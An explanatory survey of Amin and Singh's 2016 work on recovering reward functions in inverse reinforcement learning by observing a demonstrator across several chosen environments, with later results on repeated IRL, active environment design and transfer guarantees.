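# Amin and Singh (2016) on identifying rewards by observing behaviour in several environments

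## Why does behaviour in one environment fail to reveal the reward?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring someone's goals from their behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which gives numerical credit for outcomes, and a program learns behaviour that collects as much of that credit as possible. In IRL, the behaviour is given and the reward function has to be inferred. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the problem to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether watching an optimal controller reveals the costs it minimises, and to economists who tried in the 1970s to recover people's utility functions from their choices. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the problem its standard form and named its main obstacle, "degeneracy",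 meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the same behaviour optimal. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still presents IRL as inherently ill-posed for this reason.

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a preprint posted in January 2016, Amin and Singh of the University of Michigan get around this problem differently, by letting the learner watch the same demonstrator in several environments that the learner chooses. The paper remained a preprint. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) extend it in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and call it unpublished in a footnote.

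Amin and Singh motivate the problem with three everyday examples. A psychologist wants to know what drives a mouse. A marketer watches people use a website and wants to know how much they value various offers. An engineer wants a car to drive as a good driver does, but even a willing driver finds it hard to put her incentives into words. The psychologist can build the mouse another maze, and the engineer can ask the driver to cross another terrain. Earlier IRL work did not use this freedom to change the environment.

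### Ng and Russell's condition

An environment here means a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of landing in each state after each action, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward function R assigns a number to each state, which the demonstrator collects on arriving there. The discount factor sets how much a delayed reward counts. At γ = 0.8, a reward one step away counts for 0.8 of its value, and a reward two steps away for 0.64. A policy π specifies an action for every state, and it is optimal when no other policy has a higher expected total of discounted reward. The learner knows the environment, observes π and assumes that π is optimal. Behaviour in one environment fails to reveal the reward even in the more informative of Amin and Singh's two settings, where the learner sees the whole policy, including the choices the demonstrator would make in states it never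 visits.

Which reward functions make π optimal? Ng and Russell's answer, as Amin and Singh restate it, is that π is optimal for R exactly when

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 for every action a.

In the formula, R is the column of rewards, one per state. P_π is a table whose row for each state gives the probabilities of the demonstrator's next state if it follows π. I is the identity matrix, and the inverse (I − γP_π)⁻¹ equals the infinite sum I + γP_π + γ²P_π² + …, with one term for the current step, one for the next, and so on, each discounted by another factor of γ. Multiplying R by this sum gives the value of every state, which is the total discounted reward the demonstrator can expect from that state onward if it keeps following π.

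The remaining factor, P_π − P_a, compares following π for the next step with taking action a, whose table is P_a. The difference is the value of wherever π leads minus the value of wherever a leads, with the demonstrator following π afterwards in both cases. The condition therefore holds when no single departure from π, in any state, does better than π. This makes π optimal, because in a problem of this kind, a policy that no one-step departure improves can't be improved by any other plan. Oh's robotics lecture, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives the condition from the equations for an optimal policy. The reward of the current state drops out of the derivation because the demonstrator receives it whatever it does next.

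For a given environment and policy, every entry in those matrices is known, so each inequality requires a weighted sum of the unknown rewards to be at least zero. Geometrically, this keeps only the reward functions on one side of a flat surface. Amin and Singh also set a minimum and maximum for each reward, which makes the region bounded. The reward functions that meet all these constraints form the consistent set, which is a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and no dents. Because the set is convex, any weighted average of two reward functions that fit the behaviour also fits, so if two different reward functions fit, infinitely many do. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, measure ambiguity by the volume of this region and show that some ambiguity remains even after unlimited feedback from a single environment.

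### Three states

Suppose there are three states, A, B and C, and the demonstrator can move from any state to any other in one step, or stay put. It always goes to C. Under this policy, the value of a state is its own reward plus a discounted stream of C's reward, which is the same for every starting state. That stream cancels when one state's value is subtracted from another's, so the optimality condition reduces to R(C) ≥ R(A) and R(C) ≥ R(B).

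Several reward functions, written in the order A, B, C, fit this behaviour. The function (0, 0.1, 1) describes a demonstrator who wants C and slightly likes B, (0.9, 0, 1) describes one who would be almost as happy in A, and (0, 0, 0) describes one who does not care and happens to go to C. If rewards can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, exactly a third of all reward functions fit, because each of the three states is the best in an equal share of them. Watching for longer does not help, since the demonstrator only goes to C again.

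This ambiguity doesn't matter to a learner who only wants to get around in the same environment, because it can copy the policy. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version: if the demonstrator shows every action that is optimal for it, the remaining ambiguity does no harm as long as the learned reward is used only in the environment where it was learned. Their guarantee no longer holds once the transition probabilities or the discount factor change. In the three-state example, if the way to C is blocked, the demonstrator with rewards (0, 0.1, 1) goes to B, while the one with (0.9, 0, 1) goes to A. Cao and colleagues make the same point about economic forecasting, where predicting what people will do after a change of policy requires knowing the rewards they actually face, not just a reward that fits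 their past behaviour.

Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, and earlier IRL methods mostly picked one. Ng and Russell suggest choosing the reward function that most separates the observed policy from its alternatives. In the example, that is (0, 0, 1), which makes A and B worth the same. This is wrong for both of the demonstrators who want something. If C is blocked, a learner using this reward function has no reason to prefer A to B, although for one of those demonstrators the difference is 0.9 on a scale of 1.

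### Moving the walls

Amin and Singh illustrate their alternative with a maze drawn on a grid, where each square is a state and thick lines are walls. From every starting point, the demonstrator takes a shortest route to a square x and stays there. This could mean that x carries a large reward and every other square carries none. It could also mean that another square, y, carries a smaller reward, and that the demonstrator chooses a route through y when several routes to x are equally short. The behaviour in this maze is the same under both explanations, so observing it cannot show which one is correct.

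A second maze, with the walls rearranged, lets the learner infer that y is rewarding. The learner can infer more from a third maze, where the demonstrator heads for y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4 steps away.

That choice puts a lower bound on y's reward relative to x's. Suppose only x and y carry reward and the demonstrator stays at whichever one it goes to. Settling at y after 4 steps is worth γ⁴R(y)/(1 − γ), and settling at x after 11 steps is worth γ¹¹R(x)/(1 − γ). Choosing y therefore implies that R(y) is at least γ⁷R(x), which is about 21% of R(x) at a discount factor of 0.8. If the demonstrator still walked to x from some square without crossing y, that would give an upper bound on the ratio. Behaviour in the first maze could not show that y had any value, but two changes to the walls make it possible to start estimating how much.

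Each new environment adds constraints to the polytope, and the true reward function must satisfy all of them. The set of reward functions consistent with several experiments is the intersection of the sets consistent with each one, so it can never grow as experiments are added. How much it shrinks depends on which environments are chosen, and no choice of environments can remove all of the ambiguity.

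### Two kinds of unidentifiability

Amin and Singh therefore divide the ambiguity into two kinds. Experimental unidentifiability is the ambiguity that remains because the environments used so far have not distinguished between two different reward functions, such as the two accounts of the first maze. Representational unidentifiability, which no experiment can remove, consists of the choice of zero point and unit, and the constant reward.

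Amin and Singh call two reward functions behaviourally equivalent if they have the same set of optimal policies in every environment on the same states, whatever the actions, transition probabilities and discount factor (Definition 1). They show that R is behaviourally equivalent to αR + c for any positive number α and any constant c added to every state (Theorem 2).

A constant reward c gives every state the same value, c/(1 − γ), so where the next step leads makes no difference and the constant contributes zero to Ng and Russell's condition. Multiplying R by a positive α multiplies both sides of every inequality by α, so the same inequalities hold. A demonstrator therefore has no reason to act differently if every reward rises by one unit or is converted from dollars to cents.

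A reward function can be put in canonical form by subtracting its lowest reward from every reward, then dividing by the difference between the highest and lowest, so that the results run from 0 to 1. For example, (1, 2, 3, 4) becomes (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). A constant function becomes all zeros. Two reward functions are behaviourally equivalent exactly when their canonical forms match (Theorem 3).

Half of that follows from Theorem 2. For the other half, Amin and Singh have to show that any two different canonical forms lead to different behaviour in some environment, which they do by constructing one. If the two forms disagree about which states are worst or best, a choice between two states reveals the difference. The harder case is a pair such as (0, 0.1, 1) and (0, 0.5, 1), which rank the states A, B and C in the same order. An environment can distinguish these by giving the demonstrator a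 choice between B for certain and a lottery that leads to C with probability 0.3 and to A otherwise. The lottery is worth 0.3 on either scale, so a demonstrator who values B at 0.1 takes the lottery and one who values B at 0.5 chooses B. Behaviour can therefore reveal the size of a preference as well as its direction. Amin and Singh use lotteries of this sort in their binary search for a learner with full control of the environment.

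Every policy is optimal under the constant reward (0, 0, 0), so indifference remains a possible explanation for whatever the demonstrator does, in any number of environments. Yet by Theorem 3 the constant reward is not equivalent to any other kind. A demonstrator who wants C has few optimal policies, while an indifferent one has all of them. The learner cannot observe this difference because it sees only what the demonstrator did, not what else would have been optimal. Calling this ambiguity "representational" stretches the word a little, because indifference and wanting C are different preferences rather than one preference expressed in different units.

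Under Definition 2, an algorithm succeeds at identification if it outputs a behaviourally equivalent reward function for every demonstrator whose reward is not constant. If the reward is constant, any output is accepted. No stricter definition is possible because an indifferent demonstrator might act exactly like one who wants C, and an algorithm that always recognised the indifference would then get the other demonstrator wrong. Definition 3 allows an error of up to ε in each state when canonical forms are compared. For example, if the true reward is (0, 0.1, 1), a guess of (0, 0.15, 1) passes at ε = 0.05.

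The exemption is reasonable, but it means the learner has to assume, without evidence from the experiment, that the demonstrator wants something. Amin and Singh acknowledge this in a footnote, noting that in practice one studies agents believed to have non-trivial rewards.

### Is the representational kind superficial?

Amin and Singh think that the representational part is in some ways superficial and best ignored. For predicting one demonstrator they are right about units and zero points, and the definition of equivalence is what makes them right: two functions with the same canonical form have the same optimal policies everywhere, so no prediction about an optimal demonstrator can depend on which of them the learner holds. (A demonstrator who does not act optimally brings in an ambiguity of another sort, about how its rewards turn into behaviour at all.)

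Theorem 3 assumes that rewards depend only on the state. If a reward can also depend on the move from one state to the next, more than its shift and scale remains undetermined. Cao and colleagues cite a 1999 result by Ng and others that adding a bonus for entering a state and a penalty for leaving it, sized to cancel after discounting, leaves the optimal policies unchanged under any transition probabilities. A learner who allows for such rewards cannot rely on the simple canonical form.

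The scale of the inferred reward also matters once someone adds that reward to something else. Amin and colleagues do this in 2017. They repeat that what remains after identification is "merely representational and of no real consequence", but in their new set-up the human pursues the sum of a hidden personal reward and a known task reward, and only the constant shift remains undetermined. If the hidden reward for states A, B and C is (0, 0.1, 1) and the task pays 0.7 for being in A, the sum is (0.7, 0.1, 1) and the human goes to C. If the hidden reward is halved, the sum is (0.7, 0.05, 0.5) and the human goes to A. The scale factor, which made no difference in 2016, now affects behaviour, so behaviour can reveal it.

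Adding up several people's rewards raises the same difficulty, but without a known task reward to compare them against. If one person's rewards for places A, B and C are (0, 0.6, 1) and another's are (1, 0.6, 0), the sum is (1, 1.2, 1), and B is the best place for them to share. Doubling the first person's rewards changes nothing that person would do alone, but it makes C the best place to share. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) raises this objection to summing rewards, and adds that economists and moral philosophers have long doubted whether utility can be compared between people at all. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) proposes giving everyone the same maximum and minimum, which is equivalent to using the canonical form as a common unit. Behaviour gives no evidence for this rule, which is a rule about fairness. Someone who barely minds where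 they end up would count for as much as someone who minds a great deal. *Policy Aggregation* instead uses voting rules, which need only each person's ranking of the possible policies.

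## How can a learner who designs the environments recover the reward?

For any two reward functions with different canonical forms, there is an environment in which the demonstrator would behave differently under one than under the other. A learner who does not yet know the reward still has to decide which environments to build. Amin and Singh first solve this problem for what they call an omnipotent experimenter, a learner who can set the transition probabilities freely. This learner can let the demonstrator move from any state to any other in one step, or make an action lead to different states with chosen probabilities.

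Amin and Singh's algorithm needs only two actions in each state. If a state has more, the learner makes the extra ones duplicates of these two. The algorithm first finds the best and worst states with a knock-out tournament, then uses binary search to place each remaining state on the scale between them.

### Stay or switch

For the tournament, the learner divides the states into pairs. In each state, one action keeps the demonstrator in place and the other moves it to the partner state. The demonstrator can stay in either state forever, so its choice depends only on which of the two has the higher reward. If it stays in s rather than switching to s′, then R(s) ≥ R(s′), and if it switches, R(s) ≤ R(s′). This holds at every discount factor, because the demonstrator receives the chosen state's reward at the same time steps either way.

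One experiment tests all the pairs at once, since the learner sees the demonstrator's choice in every state. Each experiment eliminates half of the candidates for best state, so log₂ d experiments are enough for d states. The search for the worst state works the same way, and it can use the same experiments because the winners and losers form separate groups after the first round.

For example, suppose four states have rewards R = (2, 5, 4, 12), whose canonical form is (0, 0.3, 0.2, 1). The first experiment pairs state 1 with 2 and state 3 with 4, and the demonstrator settles in 2 and 4. The second experiment pairs the preferred states, 2 and 4, with each other, and does the same with the other two, 1 and 3. The demonstrator prefers 4 to 2 and 3 to 1, so state 4 is the best and state 1 the worst. The learner can't tell that the rewards of states 4 and 1 are 12 and 2, so it assigns them 1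 and 0.

### Stay or gamble

In the second stage, the learner makes the best and worst states impossible to leave. In every other state, the demonstrator can either stay forever or take a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state with probability 1 − α. On the canonical scale the gamble is worth 1 − α, so the demonstrator gambles if the state's reward is below 1 − α and stays if it is above, again regardless of the discount factor.

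The learner raises α if the demonstrator gambles, to make the next gamble worse, and lowers α if it stays. Each state has its own α, so the same experiments can serve the searches for all the states. In the four-state example, three more experiments go as follows.

| Experiment | State 2: offer and choice | Reward of state 2 lies in | State 3: offer and choice | Reward of state 3 lies in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
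| 3 | α = 0.5, gamble | 0 to 0.5 | α = 0.5, gamble | 0 to 0.5 |
| 4 | α = 0.75, stay | 0.25 to 0.5 | α = 0.75, gamble | 0 to 0.25 |
| 5 | α = 0.625, gamble | 0.25 to 0.375 | α = 0.875, stay | 0.125 to 0.25 |

For state 2, three offers have narrowed α to the interval from 0.625 to 0.75, and the midpoint gives an estimated reward of 0.3125. For state 3, the estimate is 0.1875. Both estimates are within 0.0125 of the true rewards, although after three offers the learner can only be sure that they are within 0.0625.

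Each further experiment halves the possible error, so reducing it to at most ε takes about log₂(1/ε) experiments. With the tournament's log₂ d experiments, the total grows as log(d/ε). Amin and Singh's Theorem 4 guarantees the accuracy, and they write the number of experiments as O(log(d/ε)), where O means "up to a constant factor". With 1,024 states and ε = 0.01, ten experiments find the best and worst states and six more measure the rest.

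The learner needs only sixteen experiments partly because each one reveals 1,024 choices. If it saw only one run from one starting state at a time, it would need a separate run for each comparison, or about 7,700 in the same sixteen environments.

### An old way of measuring utility

Economists and philosophers have long used gambles in this way. Frank Ramsey proposed the idea in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed it in 1944. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If Bangkok is exactly as good to her as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has a value of 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. Amin and Singh's gamble measures the same thing, with a permanent stay in a state instead of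 a holiday. The learner doesn't have to ask the agent when it is indifferent, because it can find that point by binary search, using only the choices it observes.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern start from axioms about preferences and prove that anyone who satisfies them can be described as maximising expected utility, whereas Amin and Singh assume the maximising from the start. One of the axioms, independence, requires that an outcome shared by two lotteries make no difference to the choice between them, and many people violate it. They prefer a sure $2,400 to a lottery that has a 1% chance of paying nothing and otherwise pays the same or slightly more, yet they accept the same extra 1% risk when both options will probably pay nothing. Every offer in the second stage is a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble, so a demonstrator who especially likes certainty would stay too often, and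 the learner would overestimate the rewards of the states in the middle.

### What the proof assumes

The guarantee depends on several assumptions, which look stronger when the demonstrator is a real mouse.

- There are finitely many states, and the learner knows what they are. The mouse may distinguish between places that the psychologist counts as one.
- The reward depends only on the state and stays the same across environments. A mouse that has eaten its fill in one maze may care less about food in the next.
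- The learner knows the transition probabilities, and so does the demonstrator. A mouse that has never pressed a lever can't know that it leads to the best state with probability 0.375, so its first choices reflect its guesses as well as its wants.
- The learner observes the whole policy, including choices in states that the mouse might never reach.
- The demonstrator acts exactly optimally. If it stayed by mistake at the first offer in state 2, the learner would rule out every value below 0.5, and no later experiment would correct the error of at least 0.2.

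Amin and Singh call it "unrealistic" to imagine that a learner can influence the environment arbitrarily, and they later restrict the choice of environments. The result is still useful as a proof of principle, because it shows that an optimal demonstrator's behaviour contains enough information to recover the reward, except for its zero point and unit.

### Adding a known task reward

In a 2017 sequel, presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, Amin and colleagues apply the idea to AI safety. They address reward misspecification, in which designers write down a goal that leaves out something they care about. For example, a car rewarded for parallel parking might park successfully but box in its neighbours. In one version of their abstract, they argue that the usual heuristics for choosing one reward function from the many that fit the observed behaviour "do not address AI safety".

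Here the human maximises θ + R. R is the known task reward, and θ is a hidden reward that covers such things as health, money and moral principles and stays the same in every task. The learner picks any state as a reference and sets that state's hidden reward to 0. It then builds a single environment where the human can either stay in her current state forever or move permanently to the reference state. The learner changes only R between tasks.

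Suppose a state's hidden reward θ is 0.3, and the learner knows only that it lies between −1 and 1. With no task reward, the human stays, so θ is at least 0. With a task reward of −0.5, she leaves, so θ is at most 0.5. With −0.25, she stays, so θ is between 0.25 and 0.5. As before, the learner can search all the states in parallel. Any state can serve as the reference, so the learner doesn't need a tournament, and the number of demonstrations is O(log(1/ε)) however many states there are. Seven demonstrations are enough for an error of 0.01.

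The answers come in units of the task reward, so they also fix the scale of θ if the learner knows what the task reward is worth to the human. Offering her money would fix the scale only if the learner already knew how much she values a dollar.

### When the learner cannot choose the tasks

An assistant at work has to take the tasks it is given, so Amin and colleagues also study a version where "nature" chooses the tasks, which in the worst case means an adversary. The learner proposes a policy for each task. If the policy is worse than the human's best one by more than ε, this counts as a mistake, and the human demonstrates what she would have done.

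Nature might repeat one task forever, in which case the learner could safely copy the human but would never identify θ. Amin and colleagues therefore bound the number of mistakes instead, proving that the learner makes at most O(d² log(d/ε)). Here d is the number of states other than the reference state, or the number of features if the reward is a weighted sum of features such as speed and distance from other cars.

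The proof uses an ellipsoid, a stretched ball in d dimensions, that always contains θ. The learner acts as if the centre of the ellipsoid were the true hidden reward. When it makes a mistake, the human's policy is better than the learner's by more than ε under θ, but no better under the centre. The mistake therefore determines a plane through the centre, and the learner knows which side of it contains θ. The learner discards the other half and draws the smallest ellipsoid that contains the remaining half.

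Each mistake divides the volume by at least e^(1/(2(d+1))), a reduction of about 4.4% when d = 10. The cuts never remove reward functions within ε/2 of θ in every coordinate, because such small differences could not account for a loss greater than ε. The volume therefore has a lower limit, and comparing that limit with the starting volume shows that the learner can make at most 2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε) mistakes, or about 1,065 when d = 10 and ε = 0.1.

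No algorithm can avoid all mistakes. Amin and colleagues describe an adversary who asks about one coordinate of θ at a time and sets the task reward so that staying and leaving look equally good, given what the learner knows. The learner guesses wrong about half the time, and each answer only halves the remaining range. The learner therefore makes Ω(d log(1/ε)) mistakes, meaning at least a constant times d log(1/ε). With d = 10 and ε = 0.1, the proof guarantees only about five mistakes, so the gap between the two bounds is wide.

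Much of the gap comes from the use of ellipsoids. Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues (2021), in *Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms*, study similar feedback, where a navigation service recommends a route and then records which one the user takes. They cut through the centre of gravity of the remaining region. Grünbaum's theorem guarantees that each cut removes at least 1/e (about 37%) of the volume, in any number of dimensions. Using this figure in Amin and colleagues' argument lowers the limit from 1,065 mistakes to about 80, though finding a centre of gravity takes more computation than updating an ellipsoid.

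### Supervision and the size of mistakes

This scheme demands a lot of the human, who must judge every policy the learner proposes. Amin and colleagues consider this reasonable because she only has to say whether the loss exceeds ε, and because a loss she fails to notice should arguably not count as a mistake. The second argument is weak where safety is concerned, since people can overlook losses that are serious by their own standards. The bound also limits only the number of mistakes, so a disastrous proposal counts the same as one whose loss barely exceeds ε.

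The main bound assumes that each demonstration reveals the discounted time the human's policy spends in each state, but in practice the learner may see only a single run. Amin and colleagues therefore have the human start from the state where the learner went wrong, because a run from the usual starting point might never get there. The learner collects a batch of these runs before each cut to average out chance. Batching multiplies the bound by roughly 1/ε², a factor of 100 at ε = 0.1.

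Recovering θ itself requires more control. If the environment is fixed but the learner can choose the task rewards, it can identify θ with O(d² log(d/ε)) well-chosen tasks, provided that the available policies lead to sufficiently different states. The less the policies differ in this way, the larger the remaining error, and if every action has the same effect, the learner can infer nothing about θ from the human's behaviour.

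More recent work measures the total loss instead of counting mistakes. A learner whose losses always stay just below ε makes no mistakes by Amin and colleagues' count, but its total loss keeps growing. Gollapudi and colleagues limit the total loss over T rounds to O(d log T). *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2026) limits it to less than 13√d over any number of rounds, when the hidden weights and the options all have length at most 1. No algorithm can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor.

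A limit on total loss also limits the number of mistakes, since each mistake adds more than ε to the loss, but this limit grows as 1/ε rather than log(1/ε). In one respect, Gupta and colleagues require less of the expert than Amin and Singh do, because the expert's choice only has to be at least as good as the learner's recommendation. Gupta and colleagues' algorithm never rules out any candidate for the hidden weights, so the learner can make nearly perfect recommendations without identifying what the expert wants.

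## How much can be learned when only some environments are available?

A psychologist can move the walls of a maze but can't build one in which a single step takes the mouse from the bottom corner to the top. The binary search over lotteries depends on such moves. Amin and Singh therefore also consider a learner with a fixed set of environments and a budget of B experiments. Trying every environment would give the learner all the information it can get, but each experiment takes time and effort, so it matters which environments it tries first.

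### The greedy rule

Amin and Singh measure progress by how much volume the experiments remove from the consistent set. The learner can't know beforehand how much an experiment will remove, because that depends on the demonstrator's response, so the greedy rule is based on the least informative outcome. For each available environment, the learner looks at the responses that would be optimal under some remaining reward function and finds the one that would remove the least volume. The learner then picks the environment where this minimum is largest.

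Take the three states A, B and C again, with rewards anywhere between 0 and 1 and a menu of two environments. In the first, the demonstrator can settle in any of the three states. In the second, it can't reach C, so it must settle in A or B. Whichever state the demonstrator chooses, the first environment removes two thirds of the volume and the second removes half, so the greedy rule starts with the first. If the demonstrator goes to C, repeating the first environment might remove nothing, while the second would halve what is left, so the learner uses the second next.

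The second environment would have removed half of the original volume if it had been used first, but after the first experiment it removes only a sixth. A measure of progress with such diminishing returns is called submodular. The same experiment with the same outcome never removes more volume later than it would have earlier, because the outcome rules out a fixed set of reward functions, and earlier experiments may already have ruled out some of them.

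### Why greedy selection is nearly optimal

Choosing one step at a time could in principle go badly wrong, since two environments might be informative only in combination. Amin and Singh's Theorem 5 limits the damage. Let OPT_n be the largest volume that any strategy can be sure of removing with n experiments, even one that plans far ahead and adapts to every response. The greedy rule comes within ε of OPT_n if it has a budget of

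B = n ln(OPT_n/ε) experiments.

The proof looks at the gap between OPT_n and the volume that the greedy rule has removed so far. The main step is to show that some environment on the menu closes at least 1/n of this gap, however the demonstrator responds. If that were false, every environment would have a response that closed less than 1/n of the gap. Imagine a demonstrator who always gives those responses. The best n-experiment strategy would still remove a volume of OPT_n, so its n experiments would have to close the whole gap. But each would close less than 1/n of it alone, and because of diminishing returns, they can't remove more together than the sum of what they remove separately. They would fall short, which is a contradiction. (If no single reward function fits all those responses, the responses rule out everything, and the gap closes anyway.)

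Each greedy experiment therefore leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/n of the gap, so after B experiments the gap is at most e^(−B/n) OPT_n. Setting this bound equal to ε and solving for B gives the formula. With the starting volume scaled to 1 and ε = 0.01, the greedy rule needs at most about 4.6 times as many experiments as the strategy it is compared with. If that strategy uses 10 experiments, the greedy rule needs at most 47.

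However, volume is a poor guide to accuracy when there are many states. With 100 states, a cube whose sides are 95.5% of their original length has 1% of the original volume. A learner could rule out 99% of all reward functions and still know almost nothing about the reward of any particular state. Narrowing every state's range to a tenth of its original width reduces the volume to 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of the original, and with ε that small, the factor of 4.6 becomes 230.

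The learner also cannot compute the exact rule in general, because it would have to examine every environment and every remaining reward function. A 10 × 10 grid has 180 places for a wall between neighbouring squares, so there are about 10⁵⁴ possible mazes. Amin and Singh's simulations therefore approximate the rule. In each round, the program draws ten random mazes, estimates the volumes from 1,000 reward functions sampled from the consistent set, and picks the best maze.

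### The maze simulations

In each simulation, one random square of a 10 × 10 maze was worth 10, five squares were worth 1 and the other 94 were worth nothing. The discount factor was 0.8. The demonstrator was a simulated agent that acted optimally, and the learner saw its whole policy. Amin and Singh measured the largest error in any square and averaged it over 20 runs.

Learning from one maze worked badly. Amin and Singh tried 1,300 single-environment variants, and even the best had an error above 5. With 25 mazes, greedy selection reduced the error to 0.2687 (± 0.0302), while the better of two methods that picked mazes at random reached 0.9691 (± 0.2431). Greedy selection reached a similar error, 0.9678, with only 16 mazes. The random methods also seemed to stop improving, perhaps because typical random mazes provided no more information.

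An error near 1 is serious even on a scale of 10, because a learner who valued the best square correctly but thought the five small rewards were worth nothing would have a maximum error of exactly 1. The random methods' average is therefore compatible with missing a small reward entirely, though the task included telling small rewards from none. The greedy method's error was below 1 in all 20 runs, since even one error as large as 1 would have raised the standard error above 0.0302.

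After each round the learner still has to pick one reward function from the consistent set. Amin and Singh extend Ng and Russell's selection rule for this, with a penalty on large rewards that favours solutions with many zeros. This suited the test, where 94 of the 100 squares were worth nothing, but it might work badly for a demonstrator who cares a little about many things. Smaller penalties gave similar results, while a penalty about twice as large began to push every estimate to zero.

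Amin and Singh also ran a version in which the learner sees only the routes the agent takes. To keep the calculation manageable, the program fills in arbitrary choices for the squares where it did not see the agent act. This can exclude the true reward function, because the agent might have chosen differently in those squares.

### Learning what matters for performance

Reducing volume treats every difference between reward functions as equally worth settling, but a learner may only need the reward to act well in new environments. It doesn't need to know how bad stepping on lava is, for instance, if there is always a good way around. In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024) therefore choose environments by how much the learner would lose in them. The learner keeps a probability distribution over reward functions and looks for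 the environment where its best available policy would lose the most, on average, compared with policies made by someone who knew the reward. This average loss is called Bayesian regret.

Suppose the learner thinks that (0, 0.1, 1) and (0.9, 0, 1) are equally likely to be the rewards for A, B and C. In an environment where it can reach C, it can go there and lose nothing under either reward function. Where it cannot, A is the better choice, and choosing it loses 0.1 per step if the first reward function is true and nothing if the second is. The average loss is 0.05, so the learner asks for a demonstration in an environment without C. The learner can stop once the largest average loss across the available environments is zero. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the average of the remaining reward functions then produces an optimal policy in every available environment. The learner may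 still not know which of those functions is true.

In their first test, an expert headed for the nearest of three goals in a maze with lava, and the learner saw two demonstrations per maze. When the mazes were chosen by regret, the learner located all three goals after three rounds. It did not find them all when the mazes were random. It also missed some when it watched the same maze repeatedly, because the expert only went to the nearest goal.

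Harder tests used a maze with continuous movement and several simulated robots. For the robots, the researchers varied gravity and body shape. Trained programs served as the expert. The researchers gave each method 50 demonstrations, then tested it in ten environments that were not in those demonstrations. In the table, a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 100.

| Task | Environments chosen by regret | Environments chosen at random | One environment | Copying the expert's actions |
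|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 ± 2 | 53 ± 12 | 52 ± 7 | 22 ± 0 |
| Hopper | 52 ± 4 | 56 ± 4 | 34 ± 4 | −6 ± 1 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 ± 13 | 40 ± 11 | 16 ± 7 | −14 ± 1 |
| Swimmer | 69 ± 12 | 53 ± 5 | 44 ± 8 | 130 ± 1 |

In the maze environments from which the learner could request demonstrations, the scores were 68 when it chose environments by regret, 52 when it chose at random and 33 with a single environment. Choosing carefully therefore helped in the maze, and apparently with Swimmer. For Hopper and HalfCheetah, random choice did about as well, and most of the benefit came from seeing more than one environment. Inferring a reward isn't always worthwhile. With Swimmer, the same movements worked under every change, and plain copying easily did best.

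The regret method also requires a lot of computation. The number of policies to optimise grows with the square of the number of rounds, and five rounds with a simulated robot took between half a day and a full day on one machine.

Other researchers still target uncertainty about the reward directly. *AMBER*, a 2024 workshop paper by Nitschke, Ankile and colleagues, uses information theory to generate environments and describes finding informative ones efficiently as an open question. In *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar and colleagues (2025) choose the demonstrations they expect to reduce uncertainty the most. In small artificial gridworlds, this improved the learner's knowledge of the reward and the performance of policies based on it.

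### A guarantee for transfer

Kleine Buening and colleagues had no theorem about how many demonstrations their method needs, but Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) prove one for a related method in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that the expert is more likely to choose better actions but doesn't always choose the best one, and that the learner knows how random the expert's choices are. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the learner has to find the weights.

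The method treats an environment as informative about a combination of weights if a small change in that combination would noticeably change what the expert does there. If the expert's behaviour would stay the same, no number of demonstrations in that environment can help. The learner adds up the information it has collected about each combination, then requests a demonstration in the environment that would add the most relative to what it already has. These calculations require a rough estimate of the reward, so the learner begins by visiting all the environments in turn.

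Villin and colleagues prove that after n rounds with m demonstrations each, the learner's loss in the worst environment on the menu is at most of order

d⋆ d_U/(nm),

leaving out logarithmic factors. Here d_U is the number of independent combinations of weights that the menu can reveal, and d⋆ grows with the noise in the demonstrations. The result requires that the warm-up takes no more than half the rounds and that m is not too large. The number of environments on the menu affects the length of the warm-up but not this rate. When the learner simply keeps taking turns, the analysis gives a bound with the number of environments in place of d_U, which is worse if the menu is long and repetitive.

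The loss thus roughly halves each time the number of rounds doubles. This is much slower than the omnipotent learner's binary search, where each experiment halves the possible error.

For an environment outside the menu, the bound has a second term, an error that more demonstrations can't reduce and only a better menu can remove. If A is closed off in every available environment, the learner can't find out what the demonstrator would give up to go there, so it may choose badly once A opens.

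In Villin and colleagues' experiments, choosing environments actively made no difference when they all revealed the same things, and helped most when some were much more distinctive than others. After 100 demonstrations from a set of the second kind, the worst loss in 1,000 new environments was 0.126 with active selection and no warm-up, 0.165 with Kleine Buening and colleagues' method, and 0.196 with using the environments in turn. With 100 mazes to choose from, active selection needed 20 demonstrations to match what using them in turn achieved with 100, hence their figure of "up to five times fewer".

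The version that did best in the mazes left out the warm-up, so it differs slightly from the one in the theorem. The full two-phase method did worse at first and took about 60 demonstrations to catch up. Choosing all the mazes in advance did worse than alternating between choosing a maze and seeing a demonstration, so responding to earlier demonstrations does seem to matter. The experts were again simulated, in environments small enough for exact calculation.

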